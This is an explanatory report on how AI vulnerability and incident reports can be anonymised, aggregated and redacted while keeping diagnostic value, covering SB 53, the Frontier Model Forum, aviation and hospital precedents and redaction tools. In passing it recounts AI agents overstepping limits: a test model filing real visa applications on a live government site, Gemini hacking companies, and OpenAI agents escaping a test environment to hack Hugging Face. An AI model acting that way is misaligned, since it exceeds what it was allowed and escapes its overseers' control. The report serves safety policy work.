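# Anonymising and aggregating AI vulnerability reports: methods, costs and limits

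## What AI vulnerability reports contain and what developers want kept out of them

An AI vulnerability report describes a flaw, near miss or incident in an AI system, along with its cause and remedy if the writer knows them. The company that built the model (the developer) can share the report with other developers, a regulator, an outside assessor or the public. A recipient is anyone who receives the report or a statistic made from it. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear energy, where a near miss at one operator can show the others what to check.

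Developers hesitate to contribute, partly because an honest report describes how they work. To explain why a safeguard failed, an engineer may have to write down where the training data came from, in what order the company processed it and which test nobody ran. The term "internal practices" here means secret facts like these about a developer's data sources, training steps, test coverage and release schedules. The same facts often give a report its diagnostic value, meaning how well it lets a recipient check for the same fault, understand its cause and fix it.

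Several techniques try to separate what developers want kept out of a report from the rest of its contents. An editor can remove details from a report, or a central body can publish totals instead of the reports. Cryptography can let developers compute a joint result without showing one another their data, and differential privacy can add a measured amount of noise to the results. Each technique has drawbacks, and they differ in what information they hide and from whom.

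### Flaws, near misses and incidents

A flaw is a weakness in a system, whether or not anyone has encountered it. For example, a developer may use a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests before the main model answers them. If the classifier fails to recognise dangerous requests phrased in a certain way, the system has a flaw. A near miss occurs when someone sends such a request but a later check happens to block the answer. An incident occurs when the answer goes out and causes harm.

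The US government's vocabulary is narrower because it concerns AI systems that act on their own. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA), defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the system to take and that compromises the limits an operator had set on the task or on human oversight. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, illustrates the definition with a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it instead. Over May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which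 the department processed.

Such an event counts under the guidance even if it harms nobody outside the developer. An event in which an attacker steered the model with planted instructions does not count, because the attacker would be the main cause. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

People disagree about whether the law should require reports of near misses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of leading developers, favours voluntary channels for them. The Forum argues that broad legal triggers for reporting would make serious reports harder to spot and companies warier of sharing early warnings. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from a think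 tank, recommends that mandatory regimes cover near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Forum's view deserves somewhat less weight because its members would have to comply with such rules, but it is plausible that companies share less when sharing can trigger a legal duty.

Confidentiality probably matters most for flaws and near misses, because incidents that affect outsiders tend to become public anyway. Fischer and Presta (2026) recount in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A flaw that a developer finds and fixes in-house may never become public, so the developer gives up more by reporting it. Hiding the developer's name is also more likely to work, because there is no news story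 to match against the report.

### What goes into a report, and what developers fear

Reports vary widely in depth. California's incident-reporting law requires four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not require the cause or the remedy. The federal guidance, as Hoefer summarises it, goes much further: developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report before they let the system resume. Another developer could learn a good deal from those records but very little from a California report, unless the filer included the cause in the statement.

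Hoefer worries most that the fuller kind of report becomes more sensitive as it becomes more useful. A candid account sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The Frontier Model Forum says companies hold back because they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability and competitive disadvantage.

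Technical methods for disguising a report mainly help protect a developer from its competitors. A regulator normally knows who submitted a mandatory filing, and a court can order a company to hand over documents however well the public version is disguised. A competitor has to rely on what it can read, and may benefit from small details such as the name of a data supplier, the order of two processing steps, a gap in a test suite or the month of a retraining run.

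### A voluntary channel: the Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025 the Forum's member firms signed an agreement to share safety information about the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. Shared information must fall into one of three categories. "Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws" includes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the training data). "Threats" covers attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who might be behind them. "Capabilities of concern" covers model abilities that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or offensive hacking.

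The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations, planning incident response and finding vulnerabilities in one's own systems. A member may turn a rival's jailbreak into a test for its own model, but using the report to improve a commercial product would fall outside the permitted uses.

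The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that, by February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and the Forum was planning to bring in companies from outside its membership. It says the scheme has led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but doesn't describe any. It also says the Forum's "legal and technical infrastructure" protects intellectual property, without explaining how the technical part works.

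Recipients can promise to limit how they use a report, but they will still know what it says. An engineer who has read that a rival filters its training data at a particular stage can't forget it when planning the next model, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the idea came from the report. One of the nine permitted uses, the "safe development of models", is already close to ordinary model-building. The pilot group is also so small that, even if a member left its name off a report, each recipient could rule itself out and have only five possible authors to consider.

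### A compulsory channel: California's SB 53

The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at NIST in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. In the United States, such reporting is so far mostly a matter for the states, and California was the first to require it. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. A developer of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal for filing reports confidentially. The findings in the California Legislature's *California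 SB 53* (2025) justify the duty by the government's need to monitor, assess and respond to new dangers, and helping other developers fix the same fault is at most a by-product.

That by-product depends almost entirely on a provision that requires the office, from January 1, 2027, to produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report.

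The office must "produce" this report and send it to the Legislature and the Governor. The provision does not expressly require the office to publish it, although a California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version said the Attorney General would have to "publish" a summary. The news site CalMatters (2025) expects that the public will see the report but will not be able to tell from it which models are dangerous, which is also the main argument against anonymity. The section sets no test for "anonymized" or "aggregated". It does not specify from whom identities must be hidden, or how many incidents or companies each figure must cover.

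When officials pass an individual incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, they must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, but they may still send it. In the yearly report, officials may not include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. Incident reports are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain the originals through a public records request. According to CalMatters, even the copies that reach lawmakers may leave out whatever the companies label a trade secret.

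No yearly report had appeared by early December 2026, and none was due. The first may contain very little. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, which excludes near misses in those categories. This affected a case in 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's view that the event fell below the threshold. As of November 30, Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout had clearly met the threshold. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from the start of 2027.

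Anonymity is hard to protect when there are few incidents. If the office has two incidents to aggregate and newspapers have covered both, leaving out the developers' names will hide almost nothing. The number of reported incidents could grow, since *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on November 18 that include wider incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, counts the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

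So one channel relies mainly on rules about use, and the other on two adjectives that its drafters did not define. People in the field recognise this gap. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security most needs. Information and incident sharing came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The scoring workshop had 14 participants, so the exact ranks mean little. The suggested projects are better evidence of the gap, because they include "privacy-preserving incident sharing mechanisms" built on anonymisation, aggregation and access control. In November 2026 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also listed incident information sharing as an area for future work.

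### An invented example

The methods are easier to compare using a single example, and the figures in this one are invented. Suppose six developers, A to F, together file 40 vulnerability reports with a common collector in one quarter. In eight of them, the developer traces the fault to a change in training data that weakened a safety classifier.

| Developer (invented) | Reports filed | Of these, caused by a change in training data |
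|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 8 |

One of C's five reports on this cause, also invented, describes a safety classifier that missed dangerous requests mixing two languages. C had bought translated examples from a data supplier to retrain the classifier. Its engineers ran a quality filter over the examples before labelling them instead of after, as they should have. The filter removed most of the examples containing both languages, so the retrained classifier saw hardly any. C's tests covered each language separately and did not reveal the gap. C has since moved the filter, retrained the classifier again and added mixed-language requests to its tests.

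For an engineer at D, the useful part is the misplaced filter. D can check its own process for the same mistake and correct it within days. With only a warning that "a classifier had trouble with some languages", D would not know what to check. But from the same passage D also learns that C buys translated data, roughly how C prepares it and what C did not test.

### Identifiers and anonymity

A direct identifier is a detail that points to the developer on its own, such as C's name, the name of its model or an engineer's email address. An indirect identifier helps narrow down who the developer is when a reader combines it with other information. In C's report, the pair of languages, the use of a supplier and the date of the retraining could all be indirect identifiers.

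These details narrow the candidate set, meaning the developers that a report could plausibly have come from. Suppose an outsider finds C's report with the name removed and starts with six candidates. If the outsider knows that only A, C and E have many users who mix those two languages, three candidates remain. If only C released a new classifier that month, the outsider has re-identified the report, meaning they have worked out which developer it concerns.

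De-identification means removing or blurring the details that point to the developer. The term describes the editing and doesn't guarantee the result. Anonymisation is de-identification good enough that a stated adversary cannot tell which developer a report concerns. The choice of adversary matters because a version of C's report that hides C from a newspaper reader might be quickly recognised by an engineer at B who buys data from the same supplier. By this standard, nobody can judge whether California's yearly report is "anonymized" until the state decides whom it is hiding the developers from.

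Aggregation means publishing totals or rates over many reports instead of the reports themselves. In the example, the collector might announce that 8 of 40 reports listed a change in training data as the cause. Readers would learn that the problem is common but not learn about the filter, so they couldn't check for it.

### Three kinds of disclosure

Developers who worry about "being exposed" may have different things in mind, and a method that prevents one can leave another wide open.

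The plainest is disclosure of identity, where a reader works out which developer a report concerns. This is what cutting out names is for.

A report can also reveal new facts about a developer whose identity is already known. Anthropic named itself in the visa episode, so anonymity could not protect it there, but it might still want to keep competitors from learning how it builds its test environments. In the invented example, C might announce the mixed-language fault itself because customers had noticed it, and still want to hide the supplier and the order of its processing steps. Only omitting those facts or making them less specific would then help C.

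The hardest case is a practice that readers can infer only from many reports together. Five of C's eight reports trace to changes in training data, compared with two of A's fourteen and one of B's nine. A reader might conclude from this that C alters its training data often, or lets changes through without a check that A and B make. This is a dataset-level secret, a sensitive fact about a whole collection that no single record contains, so an editor who cleans the reports one at a time may never notice it. The conclusion could also be false, perhaps because C looks harder for this kind of fault than the others do or reports it more openly. Even a false conclusion could put off customers, so C would have reason to mind either way.

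### Who might be reading

A method protects against particular people with particular knowledge, and three sorts of adversary matter most here.

The most capable attacker is probably a competitor that also contributes reports. B can subtract its own nine reports from any published total and study what is left, which is known as a contributor attack. B's engineers also do the same work as C's, and may share suppliers with C or have worked there. They can recognise a processing step from a partial description. The scheme cannot simply exclude B, because B is one of the recipients it is meant to help.

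An outside analyst might be a journalist, an investor, an academic or a lawyer preparing a case. Outside analysts have filed no reports, so they have none of their own to subtract from the aggregate figures. They work from public material such as release notes, research papers, job advertisements and news coverage, and can often try out the models directly. Patience may partly make up for their lack of inside knowledge.

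A compromised collector poses a different problem, because whoever gathers the 40 reports holds them unedited, names included. A hacker who gets into the collector's systems, or an employee who copies the files, can read them all. Gekker and colleagues urge operators to treat the sharing infrastructure itself as a high-value asset, since a breach could leave everyone worse off than if they had shared nothing. SB 53 addresses part of the danger by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports about a developer's internal use of its models to staff with a specific need to know. That rule is only as strong as the office's security and the honesty of its staff. Editing what the collector later publishes does not protect C against a hacker or a dishonest employee. C would have to edit the report before sending it, or use a method under which the collector never sees it.

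## Which details to remove and what the report loses without them

An editor can remove the developer's name from a report in seconds, and other developers lose almost no useful information. Most other details are harder to judge, because the same sentence may help one reader repair a system and another copy the attack. The editor needs to know how recipients will use a report before deciding what to cut.

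### Four uses of a report

A report's diagnostic value depends on how well it supports four tasks. The recipient may want to check whether its own system has the same fault, reproduce the failure under controlled conditions so that engineers can study it, and find the cause. It then has to choose a fix, preferably one that has worked elsewhere.

Which details matter depends on whose system needs repair. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that to repair their own products, they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and where the user was. C would need all of that if an outsider reported a flaw to it. D runs different models and has little use for C's version number. So the details that most directly identify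 a developer are often the ones its competitors need least.

### C's report, field by field

An editor can delete a detail, generalise it (make it vaguer) or replace it with a code. To compare the three, suppose C's report on the mixed-language fault contains further details, invented for this example. It names the model and the data supplier. The retrained classifier went live on 14 August, and C found the fault on 2 September. Before release, C had tested 1,200 requests in each language and none that mixed them. After the repair, C tested 600 mixed-language requests, and the classifier caught them all. The report also includes a transcript of one dangerous request and the answer.

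The table shows what D could still do if the editor changed only one field. The exception is the pipeline stage row, which assumes that the editor has also deleted the fix, because readers who knew that C had moved the filter to after labelling could work out where it used to be. The whole table assumes that C has already repaired its model.

| Field (invented) | Delete it | Generalise it | Replace it with a code |
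|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | All four tasks still work | "A chat model with a safety classifier": all four | "Model 1": all four, and readers can link reports on the same model |
| Dates | All four, but D can't confirm that the failures followed the retraining | "The second half of the year": same as deletion | "Day 0" and "day 19": all four, with the order intact |
| Data supplier | All four | "A data supplier": all four | "Supplier 1": all four, and readers can link reports on the same supplier |
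| Pipeline stage (filter before labelling), with the fix deleted too | Checking only | "A data-preparation step": checking; the other three only after a search | "Step 3": checking only |
| Test sizes | Checking, reproducing and finding the cause; D can't judge the fix | "More than 500 requests": all four | Same as deletion |
| Transcript | All four, if the report still describes the request | "A request that switches language mid-sentence": all four | Tags in place of names and dangerous substances: all four |
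| Fix | Checking, reproducing and finding the cause; D must work out the fix | "Changed the order of data preparation": all four | An entry in a public list of fixes: all four, if the list has a suitable entry |

The model name would matter more if C had not yet repaired the fault, because D could then send the request to C's model and see it fail. The supplier's name can be removed here without losing anything useful only because the supplier did nothing wrong. If it had sold C mistranslated examples, its name would be the most useful word in the report, because its other customers would need to check what they had bought. An editor with a fixed list of fields to delete would make the same decision about the name in both cases.

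An editor can disguise dates badly or well. "The second half of the year" covers both the retraining and the discovery, so readers can no longer see which came first. Counting days from the retraining preserves the order without revealing the calendar dates, but it doesn't help readers who want to study trends. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) examined a large survey of pilots. To protect the pilots and confidential commercial information, NASA had redacted the data and gave only the year of each response. The reviewers called this "much too coarse", because nobody could use the data to see whether, for example, bird strikes rose in summer or a new safety procedure had worked.

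In the second release of the same survey, NASA put each type of event in a separate file and shuffled the pilots' ID numbers each time, so analysts could not tell whether one pilot had given implausible answers throughout. That would have been a reason to discard the pilot's record. The National Research Council also found that NASA could easily have published more totals of hours and flights without endangering confidentiality. It concluded that NASA had rushed into redaction without fully considering how people would use the data.

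D needs to know the test size to judge how far to trust the repair. If C chose its 600 requests at random and the classifier missed none, the true miss rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). If the classifier missed none of only 30 requests, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. Replacing the exact figure with "more than 500 requests" would still support a limit of 0.6%.

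After sensible editing, C's report might read: "A safety classifier missed dangerous requests that switched between two languages. A quality filter, run before labelling, had removed most of the mixed-language training examples, and the tests covered each language separately. The developer moved the filter, retrained the classifier and saw no misses in more than 500 requests." This version omits the model, the supplier, the dates and the names of the languages, and D can still do everything with it that the original allowed. But it reveals two of C's internal practices: the order in which C processed its data and what C failed to test.

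### When the cause is the secret

The two surviving practices point to an argument that editing can't fully succeed:

- A useful report states the cause of the fault.
- The cause is often an internal practice.
- So an editor who removes every internal practice will often remove the diagnosis as well.

The example of C's filter supports both premises. Suppose D has misplaced its filter in the same way but receives a report that leaves out the cause. D tests some mixed-language requests, finds that its classifier misses them, and tries the obvious fix of buying more mixed-language examples and retraining. Its filter then removes most of the new examples. D needs to know the cause to choose a fix that works, and the cause is a fact about how C prepares its data.

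A report of a flaw in a shared open-source tool can be useful without the cause, and including the cause reveals little about the developer who reports it. Suppose B reports that version 2.3 of a free program for loading training data silently cuts off long documents and that version 2.4 does not. D can upgrade without knowing why the old version failed. If B does explain the cause, it is explaining public code. Readers learn only that B uses the program, which may be true of all six developers.

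An editor can sometimes remove a secret from a report and still explain what caused the vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues print a sample report about an attack on OpenAI models. The attacker combined two features of OpenAI's programming interface to work out the width of the models' internal layers, a design detail that companies usually keep secret. The sample report includes the widths. Another developer needs to know which features to restrict but doesn't need the widths, so an editor could delete them without making the report less useful to that developer.

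The argument also leaves out partial removal. An editor could write that "a data filter discarded rare but important examples" without saying when the filter ran. D would then have to inspect every filter it uses, which might take weeks instead of days, but it would know what to look for. C's secret may also be worth little by this stage, because C has abandoned the old order and a competent engineer would have chosen the new one anyway. A competitor learns more from a report about a method that C still uses and others have not thought of.

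So the argument is right about faults that arise in a developer's own training process, but too strong for reports in general. It is unclear how many reports involve such faults. Longpre and colleagues counted the fields on forms, not the causes in completed reports. Researchers told them that people outside a company may be unable to tell whether training data, user feedback or hidden instructions caused a flaw in a closed system. In those cases only the developer can report the cause, and it has the most to lose by doing so.

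### How aviation does it

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for passing such details to pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

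The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in its first six months, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association interview with Linda Connell, who later directed the programme's successor. The airline pilots' union had insisted that the regulator should not receive the reports. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the FAA's place.

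According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days to decide how urgent it is. An analyst may phone the reporter if something is unclear. NASA then returns the strip at the top of the form, which holds the reporter's name and address, and keeps no copy. The reporter can use the strip to prove to the FAA that they filed in time, which is one of the conditions for avoiding a penalty. After a final check, NASA adds the cleaned report to a public database and destroys the original.

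Analysts have to ask their questions before NASA returns the strip with the reporter's name. After that, they can't contact the reporter, and nobody can steal or subpoena the name from NASA.

The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they have a good idea of what a colleague might recognise. They remove the names of people and airlines and any "revealing flight details", according to a NASA (2021) presentation, and replace the airport with the code "ZZZ". Until 1995 they also removed the make and model of the aircraft, according to the FAA's notes on the database. Keeping those details probably reveals little, since many airlines fly the same aircraft. Without them, a warning about a confusing cockpit display is hard to use because readers don't know which aircraft has it.

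When a report describes an urgent problem, NASA doesn't wait for the full process to finish before removing the identifying details and alerting whoever can act on it. After an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to repaint them larger and move them closer to the runway.

By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. Both agencies have an interest in saying so, and the claim covers only leaks from NASA. Colleagues may still have recognised incidents in the database. Still, people have kept filing reports for 50 years, which would be unlikely if exposure were common. The promise of confidentiality does not extend to reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the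 authorities with the names still attached.

The work takes a fairly small staff. In early 2018 the system had 28 full-time and part-time employees, and it had received 94,302 reports the year before. The staff could not fully process every report, and only about 7% reached the public database. An AI scheme with 40 reports a quarter would need far fewer hours, but it might have more trouble finding editors who know what a rival's engineers would recognise and who don't work for a rival.

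### The American rule for hospitals

American hospitals and doctors can share reports of medical errors through patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse them in confidence. A federal regulation, 42 CFR 3.212, sets out two ways to establish that such a report no longer identifies the hospital or doctor.

One method is to delete a list of items, including names, contact details, licence numbers, web addresses, most locations more specific than a state, every part of the incident's date except the year, and any other unique number or characteristic. Whoever releases the report must also have no actual knowledge that a recipient could identify the hospital or doctor from what is left.

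The other way requires an expert in statistical methods to find that the risk of an expected recipient identifying the hospital or doctor is "very small", even if the recipient combines the report with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis. This method comes close to the definition of anonymisation used here, because the expert must consider particular readers and what they know.

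A list is cheaper and gives more predictable results, but it works best when the drafters can foresee which details will identify someone. A list drafted for AI probably wouldn't include "pair of languages". C's report might therefore comply with the list once C's name and the exact dates were removed, yet still leave only A, C and E as candidates. An expert who knew the market would probably notice this, although even an expert can miss ways of tracing a cleaned report.

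Unlike NASA's practice, the regulation allows the source of a report to be identified later. A hospital or patient safety organisation may put a code on the report for this purpose, but it may not derive the code from information about the source, and it must keep the method of decoding secret. A code like this would be useful for AI reports, because engineers at D may think of a question months after C has filed, but somebody would have to guard the key.

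The regulation also lets a patient safety organisation remove fewer details when it shares a report with another such organisation. It must still remove the direct identifiers of hospitals and doctors, but it can keep the town and the date. The recipient is bound by the same confidentiality rules, so the sender can leave in more useful detail.

### Why thousands of reporters are easier to hide than six

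In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports. A report of a misheard instruction at Airport ZZZ could fit many pilots. When several people report the same event, NASA combines their accounts into one record, which makes the record even harder to attribute to one person.

Health agencies also use size thresholds to decide which details to release. The hospital regulation lets an editor keep the first three digits of a postcode only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. *How Does the NPSD Work?*, from the federal healthcare-quality agency AHRQ, explains that a separate privacy centre removes identifying details before the data reach the national patient-safety databases. AHRQ then publishes a data element only if there is enough data to keep it confidential and reliable, according to its *NPSD Data Reporting Tools*.

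With six developers, a reader who knows nothing else has a one-in-six chance of guessing the source of a report, or one in five if the reader works for one of the other developers. Editing can stop a report's details from raising that chance, but it can't lower the chance any further because the number of developers stays the same. An expert applying the hospital standard probably wouldn't call a risk of that size "very small".

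Aviation also has an advantage in reporting causes. More than half of the 2014 to 2023 alerts listed in NASA's briefing concerned airports, navigation or air traffic control. All airlines share these, so an alert about a badly marked taxiway, like a report of a flaw in an open-source tool, can state the cause in full without exposing how any one organisation works. Developers of advanced AI share some tools but prepare their data and train their models privately, so more of their faults are likely to resemble C's filter.

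### What AI reporting forms collect

The 12 forms in Longpre and colleagues' survey vary widely in length. The form for MITRE ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53 fields, of which 15 are compulsory. OpenAI's form on the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd has seven, of which four are compulsory. Most of the forms ask for the model's name but not its version or how the reporter accessed it, so reports include those details only if the reporter adds them in a free-text box.

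These forms mostly serve outsiders who have found a flaw in somebody else's product, so their privacy features protect the reporter. Three of the 12 allow anonymous reports. The reports usually have to name the developer's system, since otherwise nobody would know whom to contact. A scheme in which developers report on themselves would instead have to conceal the system while describing the fault in depth.

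FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues designed, has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. Its main purpose is to send one report to every organisation that needs it, because the survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. The form can give developers full technical details and incident databases only public information. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it in July 2026, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

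MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative comes closer to aviation's approach. Anyone can submit an incident, and a community of trusted members receives anonymised data in return (Lawinski, 2024, *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative*). More than 15 companies joined at the start, including JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare, Intel and Microsoft. Hiding the source should be easier in this group than among six developers, because banks and hospitals also suffer AI incidents and there are many of them. However, most of these companies mainly use or defend AI systems, so they can describe an attack on a chatbot but would rarely know how its developer had filtered the training data.

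MITRE's combination of a long form and an edited output is useful because an editor can later remove details for a particular recipient, but can't restore details the form never requested. Public databases show the problem with collecting too little. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, find that existing AI incident databases often lack the information others would need to learn from an incident. The drawback of a long form is that the collector holds more secrets that someone could steal.

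Another option is to share tests or detection rules instead of the report. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) sets out a draft plan for sharing AI security incidents and near misses confidentially, with contributors from companies including Cisco, NVIDIA and Hugging Face. Where appropriate, the group would publish reusable tests and rules for detecting an attack. In C's case, it might publish a few hundred mixed-language requests. D could run them in an afternoon to see whether its classifier had the same weakness, without learning anything about C's supplier or filter. If the classifier failed, D would still have to find the misplaced filter for itself.

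## Automated detection and rewriting of sensitive passages

A collector that receives only 40 reports a quarter needs software more to make up for the shortage of expert editors who don't work for a rival than to save time. C could also run the software on its own computers to remove secrets from a report before anyone else reads it.

Four kinds of tool can find sensitive passages. Pattern rules search for text in a given format, and named-entity recognition searches for names. Trained classifiers reproduce past human decisions. Language models can follow a written description of what is confidential.

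### Pattern rules and named entities

A pattern rule describes what a piece of text looks like. An email address, for example, is a run of characters, an @ sign and a domain. The program scans the report and replaces every match. C might write rules for dates, version numbers and the codes of its internal bug tracker. Rules are fast and predictable, but they miss any sensitive text that doesn't match a pattern someone has written.

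Rule-based detection tools can raise many false alarms. The makers of SecretBench, a test collection for tools that look for passwords and access keys in computer code, ran 761 rules over public code. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the rules flagged 97,479 strings, and that human reviewers confirmed 15,084 of them as real secrets. The rules' precision, the share of flagged strings that really were secrets, was therefore about 15%. Their recall, the share of all secrets that they flagged, can't be calculated from SecretBench because it contains only strings that the rules flagged.

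A named-entity recogniser, trained on text in which people have marked the names, can find names that nobody has listed. It splits a sentence into words and labels each word as the beginning of a name, the continuation of one, or neither. In "examples from Acme Data" (an invented supplier), "Acme" begins an organisation's name, "Data" continues it, and the other words are neither. The program then joins "Acme" and "Data" into one name and replaces it with a code such as "Supplier 1".

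Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, compared the two approaches on 100 synthetic CVs containing 900 personal details. Pattern rules, plus a search for the applicant's name, caught 88.9% of the details. They missed all 100 of the referees' names, which have no fixed format and weren't available to the system in advance. Adding entity recognition raised the figure to 100%, and even the slowest version took only about 38 milliseconds per CV. This was an easy test, because every CV had the same layout and the referees shared five names. The recogniser would also have mistaken part of "pallet jack" for a person without a list of words to ignore, which the team supplied.

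The two tools together would probably remove the model's name, the supplier, the dates and the names of the languages from C's report. Neither would flag the sentence saying that the filter ran before labelling, because it contains no name and its form is not unusual.

*SafeGPT* (2026) describes an entity recogniser that learns from a company's own data, so it can pick up internal project names, and a later stage that compares the text with internal documents to find passages with a similar meaning. C could do this with its engineering notes. The collector could do the same only if C handed over the notes, which would expose far more than the report does.

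### Classifiers trained on past decisions

A sensitivity classifier learns from passages that people have already marked "release" or "withhold". It turns each passage into numbers, for instance by counting how often each word appears, and training adjusts the weight of each number until the withheld passages score higher than the released ones. The classifier then scores new passages and flags those above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more sensitive passages but also flags more harmless ones.

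Governments have the most experience with automated detection of sensitive passages, because they must review large numbers of records before releasing them. The US State Department trained a classifier on its reviewers' decisions about diplomatic cables from 1995 and 1996. The American Historical Association explains that the software sorted cables into those that could be released, those that needed protection and those it could not classify, which people then reviewed. According to the department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), the system had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024 and reduced the number people had to review by 80%.

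In a test on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, the classifier agreed with human reviewers 97% to 99% of the time, according to FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*. Agreement is a weak measure when few records are sensitive. If only 2% of the cables had needed protection, a program that released everything would have agreed with the reviewers 98% of the time.

An AI reporting scheme would struggle to copy this method. The department had two years of reviewed cables to learn from, in a similar format, and it still has people check for changes in topic. The six developers in the hypothetical example would produce only 160 reports a year, and new kinds of model would keep introducing new kinds of fault.

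### Language models with written instructions

A language model doesn't need such an archive. C writes a policy, such as "remove anything that shows where our training data came from", and gives it to the model with the report. The model returns either a list of sensitive passages or an edited text. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a small model built for this job. Its users can define a legal clause or the terms of a business deal as sensitive.

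*To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested language models on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. US agencies may withhold opinions or advice that officials give before a decision, and reviewers had marked 29% of the sentences as exempt on this ground. As with trade secrets, the sensitive sentences need not contain a name or number. The table compares several of the models with an older trained classifier.

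| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (BERT) | 73% | 71% |
| Small local model (Qwen3.5 9B), asked a plain question | 71% | 46% |
| The same model, reasoning in steps, with examples it had got wrong | 54% | 80% |
| The same model, with other copies checking its answers | 77% | 40% |
| Commercial model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), asked a plain question | 55% | 81% |

The local model missed more sensitive sentences when extra copies of it checked the first copy's answers. In versions where one copy criticised the first answer and another settled disagreements, the checkers cleared 1,087 sentences that the first copy had flagged, and 476 of those were sensitive. If a scheme uses a second model to check the first, it should probably let the second model add flags but not remove them.

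Larger models do better on some tasks. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models on 200 varied documents, using a score that rewards redacting sensitive passages and penalises redacting harmless ones. The strongest general-purpose models averaged 0.71 out of 1, and the best of the small specialised models averaged 0.58. On the 48 documents that people also redacted, the strongest general-purpose models scored 0.81 and the people scored 0.77.

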